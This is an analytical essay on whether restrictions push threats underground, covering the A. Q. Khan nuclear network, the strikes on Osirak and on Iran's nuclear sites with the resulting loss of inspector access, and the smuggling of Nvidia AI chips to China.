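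Khan's European partners may have done as much as he did to start the export business. In the first known deal, at a Dubai hotel in 1987, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Khan was not there and received less than a quarter of the money, Corera told the Carnegie Council. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London that found these partners earned much more from exporting than they had from Pakistan's orders.

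| Customer | First deal | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 | Designs, then about 500 old P1 machines in the mid-1990s and drawings of the P2 |
| North Korea | About 1997, but uncertain | Designs, a few sample centrifuges and lists of suppliers, probably in exchange for missile technology |
| Libya | 1997 | 20 assembled P1 machines, parts for 200 more, two sample P2 machines, a bomb design and part of an order for 10,000 P2 machines |

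Khan also offered his services to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap.

How much Pakistan's government knew about Khan's sales is still disputed. Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, argues that Khan sold largely on his own, using the money and freedom from oversight that the government had given him for secret purchasing. Corera mostly agrees, but thinks officials had a good idea of the exchange with North Korea. State support for Khan's earlier buying is clearer. In a State Department memo, *Pakistan—Pervez Case and Solarz Amendment*, Abramowitz (1987) concluded that the purchasing network "could not exist without" the government's protection and funding.

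### How the controls shaped the trade

Reviewing Corera's book, Perkovich (*Book Review*, 2006) compares export controls to a filter. Governments choose which components to control and how fine the filter should be. A complete centrifuge would have raised the alarm, so Khan's associates traded steel parts, magnets and electrical equipment separately, to be assembled later. Albright reports that Iraq, the only buyer to have described its methods in detail by 2001, also asked European companies for individual centrifuge parts, in some cases as samples to check machine tools it had ordered.

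Many controls also applied only above a technical threshold, which let buyers order equipment that fell just below it. Libya bought a whole workshop for making centrifuge parts. According to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006), the machinery was not necessarily on the list of controlled dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. It was still good enough because Khan's associates supplied detailed manufacturing instructions with it.

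As some countries became more careful, the network had parts made in others. In December 2001 B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's chief lieutenant, signed a $13 million contract with a Malaysian engineering company, SCOPE, for 25,000 aluminium components. The company later said it thought the components were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had weak export laws.

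Workshops in Turkey and South Africa also made equipment for Libya, although both countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Albright and Hinderstein explain in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that membership even helped the network, because companies in these countries could import from other members with almost no checks on what the goods were for.

Most of the equipment for Libya passed through a free-trade zone in Dubai, some of it more than once. This routing through a third country, called transshipment, hid the equipment's destination. Workshops sent parts to the zone with false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged the parts for Libya.

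Much of this trade was legal, and Corera cites an estimate that at least two-thirds of the network broke no law. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the treaty did not bar it from sharing the technology. The controls shifted the trade to other countries and products, but much of it remained in ordinary commerce, where customs officers could see the goods without knowing their purpose. Customs officers face the same problem with precursor shipments to Mexico.

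### Why governments waited

Khan's purchases were among the most closely watched secret activities in the world. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep monitoring him. The Washington Post named him in 1979. According to Corera, European agencies tapped his suppliers' phones and read their order books.

| What Western governments detected | When | What stopped it | Delay |
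|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases for Pakistan | By 1978 | Nothing: Pakistan still relied on foreign parts in 2006 | |
| Help for Iran | Suspected by the early 1990s | The network's exposure in 2003–2004 | About 10 years |
| The Libyan deal | About 2000 | The seizure of a shipment in October 2003 | About 3 years |

The war in Afghanistan was the main reason for the delay in the 1980s. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its enrichment plant, but offered to restore it nine months later, after the Soviet invasion made Pakistan an essential ally. Aid then came to about $600 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. American law required the government to certify every year that Pakistan did not have a bomb, and the government kept certifying this when, in Corera's view, it was fairly obvious that Pakistan had one.

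Court cases were also awkward for the alliance. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani trying to smuggle out krytrons, switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. A plea bargain let him off with deportation, as the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015) recounts. In 1987 another buyer tried to bribe a customs official for a licence to export maraging steel. Other National Security Archive documents show that some officials wanted to press Pakistan harder, but the State Department feared this would weaken the president in talks with the Soviets.

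By 2000 British and American agents had penetrated the network and knew about its dealings with Libya. They held back because they wanted all of its branches under surveillance first. If they acted sooner, Corera writes, its members might "simply go underground and emerge soon after" in a form that nobody recognised. After the attacks of September 2001 the United States also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Pakistani officials say that earlier Western warnings about Khan had not included intelligence they could act on, and Clary thinks this explanation for the delay has some merit.

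Waiting gave the network time to spread its designs. Libya received the bomb design in late 2001 or early 2002, and from 2002 members of the network began copying centrifuge designs onto CDs, which nobody can now retrieve. But the agents' fear was also reasonable, because when news of the 2003 seizure came out, some members apparently realised what had happened and destroyed evidence.

For decades, then, the authorities had a high detection rate but prevented very little harm. A drop in that rate would have mattered less than opponents of restrictions usually assume, because the authorities did not act on most of what they saw.

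### The BBC China and Khan's confession

The network collapsed within a year. An Iranian opposition group had revealed a secret site at Natanz in 2002. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in February 2003, one of them recognised the centrifuges as copies of machines he had worked on at Urenco nearly 30 years earlier. In October, British and American intelligence arranged for a German ship bound for Libya, the BBC China, to be diverted to Italy. It was carrying Malaysian-made parts for 1,000 centrifuges.

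Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States. In December it renounced its weapons programme and began handing over equipment and records. These gave the Americans evidence which Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, could no longer dismiss. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him and put him under house arrest, which ended in 2009. Khan later retracted the confession.

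Even this investigation left gaps. The BBC China was also carrying Turkish-made parts, which the searchers missed and which reached Libya in March 2004. Pakistan let the IAEA send Khan written questions but not interview him. Agents had heard members of the network talk about another customer, and in 2006 the agents were still unsure who it was.

### Did controls create the black market?

The IISS study gives some support to the view that restrictions push threats underground. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, quotes its conclusion that tighter controls on transfers between states led to the rise of private suppliers. Perkovich writes that American sanctions on Pakistan in 1990 pushed the network "into overdrive" and deprived Washington of contacts that might have helped uncover it. Corera thinks Khan acted largely out of resentment at Western attempts to stop Pakistan's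 bomb.

The point about sanctions is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s the United States had close relations with Pakistan, plenty of intelligence and considerable leverage, and the network still grew. Losing contacts in the 1990s probably made Khan harder to follow, but the United States had not acted when its contacts were better.

Private suppliers were also a poor replacement for governments. In the 1950s and 1960s, France provided Israel with a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, another bomb material. Albright writes that by 2001, countries seeking weapons had had little success for two decades in buying complete plants of this kind, so they had to collect parts instead. If controls created the black market, they did so partly by closing the much easier route of buying from governments.

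The same IISS study blames weak export controls and the fatalism of Western suppliers most of all. Many industrialists reasoned that someone else would make the sale if they did not. This is the displacement argument again, and their belief in it helped bring about the result they expected. Weak penalties also encouraged them, since the few who went to prison usually served no more than a year or two.

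The two explanations are compatible, because controls made parts valuable to smugglers while gaps in those controls made the parts easy to smuggle. The policy question is whether stronger controls would have stopped the customers or only led them to hide better.

### Libya's unassembled centrifuges

Libya offers the best evidence because it gave inspectors a credible account of what it had bought. It wanted a complete plant with 10,000 P2 centrifuges, enough to enrich uranium for about ten bombs a year. Each machine has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts.

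When the programme ended, Libya had many components but could not have assembled one complete P2 centrifuge from them. It had received no steel rotor tubes and no bellows, which connect sections of the rotor. A South African company had tried to make the rotors and failed. Libya also had two sample P2 machines, but one lacked the coating that protects the metal from corrosive uranium gas.

This favours controls on the few components that are hardest to make, because a buyer with hundreds of thousands of ordinary parts but no rotors still has no working plant. However, the seizure interrupted the order less than a year after deliveries of P2 parts began in December 2002. In their 2005 article, Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya could have completed the plant in about four or five years if nobody had exposed the network.

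Libya's own weaknesses also held it back. Khan said the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure and trained staff. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have been the limiting factor, though barriers to technology can make such problems worse. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, may not have been fully committed either. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, suggests he may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip.

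Export controls probably made Libya's purchases slower and more complicated, since a legal supplier could have sold it a finished plant with tested rotors. Intelligence and diplomacy, rather than the controls, stopped the programme. But the controls had made a long supply chain necessary, which gave intelligence agents more places to look.

### What foreign help was worth

Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of Khan's centrifuges a success for non-proliferation. Khan stole a design that Urenco had abandoned, and his plans were incomplete, partly wrong and came without the designers' practical experience. Pakistan's first machines kept breaking down. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. Because Khan's customers used the same parts,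 those parts became warning signs, and discovering one programme helped expose the others.

But comparing six years with two is a poor measure of Khan's help, because the countries that buy a design tend to be those with the least confidence in their own engineers, as Montgomery himself notes, and they might have needed much more than two years alone. Albright and Hinderstein think that Iran could probably not have enriched uranium with centrifuges without the network, whose designs let it skip many difficult steps. Iran took about 16 years to get from its first purchase to the machines at Natanz, which is slow, but nobody knows how long it would have taken without help.

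North Korea is the hardest case for Montgomery's argument. It chose the better P2 centrifuge design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery replies that its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not make that test happen sooner. He accepts that the centrifuges have since enlarged North Korea's arsenal.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues from the history of 20 countries that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. A home-made programme would be very hard to detect. If stricter controls persuaded a government to build its own simple centrifuges instead of buying abroad, they would have pushed the threat underground, leaving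 no suppliers to infiltrate and no ships to search.

So far few governments seem to have taken this route to a bomb. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges independently stopped short of weapons, which Kemp attributes to their ties with other countries and the stigma attached to the bomb. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whom Montgomery quotes, has asked why so few countries have nuclear weapons when so many could build them. Research by Hymans and others suggests that badly governed states, including many personal dictatorships, often mismanage these projects. These states most want a shortcut and are the most likely to leave a trail by buying one. Export controls may therefore work best against governments that depend on suppliers and do little against a competent government determined to build its own centrifuges.

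### Closing the gaps after 2004

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors, such as smugglers and terrorists, and to maintain effective export controls. This extended export control obligations to countries like Malaysia that had never joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But many governments lacked the money or expertise to comply, and some resented that the Security Council had imposed these rules without negotiating a treaty.

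Pakistan passed its own export control law that September, with prison terms of up to 14 years. Lin writes in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* that the previous rules had automatically exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence. But Khan had hardly needed the exemption, because nobody supervised him, and the new law did not apply to what he had already done.

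The NSG agreed in May 2004 that all its members should adopt a "catch-all" rule, which lets a government block an item that is on no list, or just below a listed specification, if it might be meant for a nuclear weapons programme. The rule makes splitting a machine into harmless-looking parts less useful, but only if an official or seller becomes suspicious. NSG members told each other which exports they had refused, but not which they had approved, so a buyer who was never refused could escape notice. Albright and Hinderstein urged members to share important approvals with each other and with the IAEA.

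The United States also expanded the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries cooperate to intercept suspicious shipments. Such searches depend on knowing which container to open, as the missed Turkish parts had shown. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wanted to go further and make export controls binding on all countries by treaty. Albright and Hinderstein thought inspectors could then check countries' reports of their exports and imports instead of relying on each government's word.

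Montgomery considers whether 3-D printing could let a country make centrifuge parts from digital files, which are easier to smuggle than aluminium tubes. He is sceptical because printing them takes practical skill and special metal powders, some already under export control. A printed centrifuge also gives off as much heat as any other, and heat probably helped outsiders find a hidden North Korean enrichment site at Kangson. If Montgomery is right, an order for maraging steel powder could become a warning sign, as an order for aluminium tubes was in Khan's day, unless the buyer learns to make the powder domestically.

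## Iraq after 1981 and Iran after 2025: bombed nuclear programmes

Force is the strongest preventive restriction because an air strike destroys equipment a government already has, whereas export controls deny it the equipment for a nuclear bomb. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 and attacked some of the sites again in 2026.

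Strikes like these can have three effects. They destroy capacity: the buildings, machines and material that a weapons programme needs. They may change the government's motive, by convincing its leaders either that only a bomb will deter the next attack or that trying to build one is not worth it. They may also reduce visibility, if the government shuts out inspectors or moves the work to secret sites. Supporters of a strike usually point to the capacity destroyed, and critics to the effects on motive and visibility.

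### What the Osirak reactor could do

Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), it first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to supply Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium for weapons. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic bomb.

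Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made differed by a factor of eight. The last column is based on 5 kg per bomb, which Reiter gives as the minimum for the most sophisticated design, though Iraq might have needed more.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | Under 8 months |

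Iraq would also have had to avoid detection. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, its staff would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site all the time, and IAEA inspectors were due every two to four weeks. Making plutonium would have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who thought the inspections would fail. Iraq had already shut inspectors out for a few months in 1980, saying an Iranian air raid had made the site unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter's argument is stronger for the reactor's first years. But Iraq had agreed to let the French technicians inspect the site only until 1989, so the safeguards might have weakened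 later.

### Iraq's secret programme

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

Three months later Saddam Hussein brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to spread out their factories, disguise them and block the heat that satellites might detect.

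Reiter reports that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The 1981 strike cannot explain all of this growth, since Iraq also sped up the work after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Some of Reiter's evidence comes from former Iraqi scientists who contradict one another, and a colleague accused one of them, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating. Still, the reported number of scientists rose more than 17-fold, so the expansion would be big even if the figures contained a large error.

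Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist", but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Reiter thinks Iraq was already seeking a bomb, and reports that Saddam Hussein ordered one in December 1979. The source for that order is Hamza's memoir, which is a reason to prefer Braut-Hegghammer's account. Both agree that Saddam became much more committed to getting a bomb after the attack.

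American investigators later reached a similar conclusion in the official Duelfer Report. According to the report, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), Iraq had to enrich uranium more secretly by the mid-1980s because it had lost the reactor and failed to replace it.

Enrichment went badly at first because the scientists chose inefficient methods and the regime's obsession with security kept them from better ones. Going underground therefore slowed the work as well as hiding it. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, which Jafar expected to be ready in 1993 or 1994. David Albright, who took part in the later inspections, estimated that Iraq could have enriched enough uranium for two bombs by 1995, and for three more a year from 1997.

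### Whether the delay mattered

Supporters of the strike can accept that it only postponed the problem. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official whom Reiter quotes, argues that the delay was long enough. Iraq had no bomb when the United States and its allies went to war over Kuwait in 1991, and UN inspectors then dismantled the programme. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated the delay at up to 15 years, and Bill Clinton called the strike "a really good thing" in retrospect.

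The length of the delay depends on whether Iraq could have cheated at Osirak without being caught. If it could, and if the reactor had started in 1982 and the French estimate was right, Iraq would have had 5 kg of plutonium by about 1983. Its secret centrifuges were not due to provide enough uranium for a bomb until 1993 or 1994, so the strike would have gained about ten years. But if the French would have noticed and cut off the fuel, Iraq could not have used the reactor for weapons, and by destroying it Israel gave Iraq a reason to build plants capable of producing weapons material.

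Jeremy Tamsett, who wrote what Reiter considers the best defence of the strike, argues that Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 vindicates it, because enriching uranium presented problems that a reactor would have avoided. Reiter answers that Iraq had also not finished designing a weapon by 1991, and would have needed a design whichever material it used. Official findings published by the Acronym Institute support his claim that the design was unfinished, describing major progress but significant remaining hurdles. Reiter's conclusion is less certain, because Iraqi scientists might have put more effort into the design if they had had plutonium in the mid-1980s.

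Pollack is right that the delay turned out to be useful, but nobody in 1981 could have planned on Iraq invading Kuwait nine years later. Fields thinks that without that war, Iraq could very possibly have built a bomb by the mid-to-late 1990s. The strike probably gained little time, because cheating at Osirak would have been hard to hide. The case for the strike is strongest for those who have little trust in inspectors, and what inspectors missed in Iraq over the next ten years gives some grounds for distrust.

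### What inspectors found after 1991

In the 1980s the IAEA checked only the material and buildings that Iraq declared, and Iraq did not declare its weapons programme. Even after losing the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq gave inspectors a list of nuclear sites that left out the ones it had built for that programme.

The first IAEA team arrived in May 1991 at Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak had stood. Allied aircraft had hit every important building there. The bombing had also destroyed evidence, and an account in the IAEA's bulletin describes how hard it was to trace a secret programme when no building or equipment remained.

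Inspectors eventually found secret enrichment sites at Tarmiya, Sharqat and Tuwaitha itself, and places where Iraq had worked on the weapon. They then destroyed the buildings and equipment, according to FAS. By the end of 1998 they saw no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of bomb material. The inspections achieved far more than the 1981 strike had, but only because Iraq's defeated government had to let the inspectors in.

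### What inspectors could see in Iran

Iran, one of Khan's customers, had a much larger nuclear industry in 2025 than Iraq had in 1981, and inspectors knew a good deal about it. In November 2024 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, visited the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, which his inspectors checked regularly (IAEA 2024).

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapon grade, on 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, or 98%, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Grossi told the Associated Press that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to NDTV's *UN Watchdog Unable to Verify Iran's Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stock in Months*.

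Inspectors already had an incomplete view of Iran's programme. In February 2021 Iran had stopped letting them into the workshops that made centrifuges, so they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had. Iran also stopped applying an agreement that had let inspectors visit places it had not declared. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes a separate investigation into undeclared nuclear material that had been going on since 2019.

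On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country board found Iran in breach of its obligations. According to FDD (2026), an American think tank, the board also accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" before inspectors could examine them. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that morning.

### What the strikes destroyed

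The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and Israel's attacks continued until 24 June. The two countries' attacks damaged eight of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, including all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran later said that attacks had also hit the new Isfahan plant.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank that Albright founded, concluded that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025). *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) reports that satellite images also showed a damaged centrifuge factory and the destruction of plants that turned uranium into metal or a form suitable for enrichment. Iran cannot quickly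 replace all of this, and its officials have said it is no longer enriching uranium.

The argument from capacity is therefore much stronger here than in Iraq, where Israel destroyed one unfinished reactor. Supporters of the strikes can also argue that inspections were preventing little harm. Inspectors measured Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, but no government had stopped it from growing. Even after the strikes, the IAEA's board several times put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The board reported Iran in September 2026, but many saw the step as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions.

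The case for the strikes is weakest on the uranium, because the 60% stock probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If Iran can still reach it, a small hidden plant could do the little enrichment that remains, and the loss of 22,000 centrifuges would matter much less. If the uranium is under rubble, Iran may have to start again with far fewer centrifuges. Any estimate of the years gained depends on whether Iran can reach the uranium.

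On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. They damaged the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and severely damaged a plant that produced heavy water, which some reactors need. The attacks showed Iran that rebuilding might invite more strikes, but the attackers first have to find what Iran rebuilds. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies the tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place for a new centrifuge programme.

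### How inspectors lost access

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began in June 2025 and soon withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors have since returned to some undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones.

| Period | Where inspectors could go |
|---|---|
| Before 13 June 2025 | Declared facilities, including the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz |
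| August 2025 – February 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, at least once each |
| March – early June 2026 | Only the Bushehr nuclear power station |
| June – August 2026 | Nowhere |
| September – November 2026 | Only Bushehr |

The partial recovery in late 2025 followed an agreement that Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed in Cairo. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information about the uranium. In February 2026 the agency's analysts saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60%. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), Iran refused the agency's request to inspect the tunnels. The second war began the day after the agency completed that report.

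Hopes rose again in June, when the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war and Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But *EU Statement, Agenda Item 6(d)*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports no inspections in the period before the board's September meeting.

In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it "does not know" the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Six days later, Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).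 The IAEA normally aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it has been unable to check Iran's stock for almost 18 months.

Iran blames the attacks for inspectors' loss of access and says that normal inspections are incompatible with its security while the threats continue. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse it of "stonewalling", since no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Iran had been restricting inspections since 2021, but inspectors still had access to Fordow and Natanz until the bombing, so the strikes led to most of the loss, and Iran's refusals have prolonged it. A government that expects another attack also has a reason to keep the location of its uranium secret.

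### Why it is too early to judge Iran

| Effect | Iraq after 1981 | Iran after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity destroyed | One unfinished reactor, poorly suited to making bombs | Three working enrichment plants and much of the supporting industry, but probably not the 60% uranium |
| Motive changed | Much stronger | Unknown |
| Visibility lost | Inspectors lost a site they could monitor, and the new programme stayed hidden for about ten years | Inspectors lost track of the uranium and the enrichment plants |

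Iran's president said in September 2025 that the country would not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. This is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because Iraq stayed in the treaty to deceive inspectors.

An argument published by the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, may explain why the two countries might react differently. An attack can discourage a government that is far from a bomb, because rebuilding is expensive and may provoke another attack. Attacking a country like Iran is riskier, because it could already make bomb material but its leaders apparently hadn't agreed to build a weapon, and an attack may persuade them to build one. But Iran's leaders have also lived through two bombing campaigns in less than a year, and might decide that a bomb isn't worth enduring a third. Outsiders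 have little evidence about which choice they favour.

Iraq's history shows the risk of judging a strike's success early. In December 1982, eighteen months after the Osirak strike, outsiders thought that Israel had ended the danger, but Iraq's secret programme was already more than a year old. Satellites and spies are better now, and Western governments already suspect Iran, so a secret programme might not stay hidden for ten years, but those governments cannot rule one out. In July 2026 Grossi told a Russian state outlet that the agency believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear sites (Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026)), but no inspector had checked.

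If inspectors return and find nearly all of the 440.9 kg, the strikes will have destroyed a great deal of capacity, and losing track of the stock will have done little harm. If some is missing, inspectors will have to work out whether the bombs scattered it or Iran moved it, and the damage may make that as difficult as it was at Tuwaitha in 1991. Grossi estimates that a tenth of the stock, about 44 kg, would be enough for a bomb.

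## Smuggling of AI chips to China

Few businesses have a use for centrifuge rotors, but large data centres need AI chips, so a smuggler who orders thousands of them can pass for an ordinary customer. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips developers use to train and run advanced AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best of these chips out of China, to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use for AI. Some chips are several times as powerful as others, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

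### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the rules repeatedly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sellers need a licence to export advanced AI chips to China |
| October–November 2023 | BIS tightens the rule and extends it to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up licensing for the whole world, but the government never enforces it |
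| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, but China then restricts H20 imports |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | Sellers need a licence for five more countries, and for overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese-owned companies |

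The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first rule restricting AI chip exports to China on 7 October 2022 and revised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Buyers of nuclear equipment had also ordered goods just below a listed specification, but in the H20's case the American government knew about the product and could count the sales.

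Some companies were unsure whether the license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still applied after the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the H200 policy. Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence for such a chip. Now the exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay American customers' orders, and it can ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese recipient must also carry out know-your-customer checks to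 establish who will use the chips, including remotely, and for what purpose. The American government therefore learns where a licensed chip is and who uses it, which it does not learn about a smuggled one.

The latest rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions.

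### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company that made the servers and sat on its board. Press reports identify the company as Super Micro Computer. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

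Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department gives a minimum for the amount sent to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, alleging that at least $510 million worth went there. According to a broader passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch, "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China.

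Super Micro had a compliance team that was supposed to prevent this. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to deceive the team. The company's auditors inspected some of them in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes. The people being inspected knew about the inspection in advance, as they had at the Soviet germ-weapons institutes.

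Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun admitted his own part in a conspiracy, but his plea doesn't prove the charges against Liaw and Chang or establish how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China.

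According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its rules. The charges came about two and a half years later. That is much less time than the decades Khan had, but prosecutors cannot bring the servers back.

### Megaspeed and the smaller cases

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, is the other very large case, but the allegations against it are at a much earlier stage. Epoch cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The remaining chips, about 50,000, could be in China, in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit.

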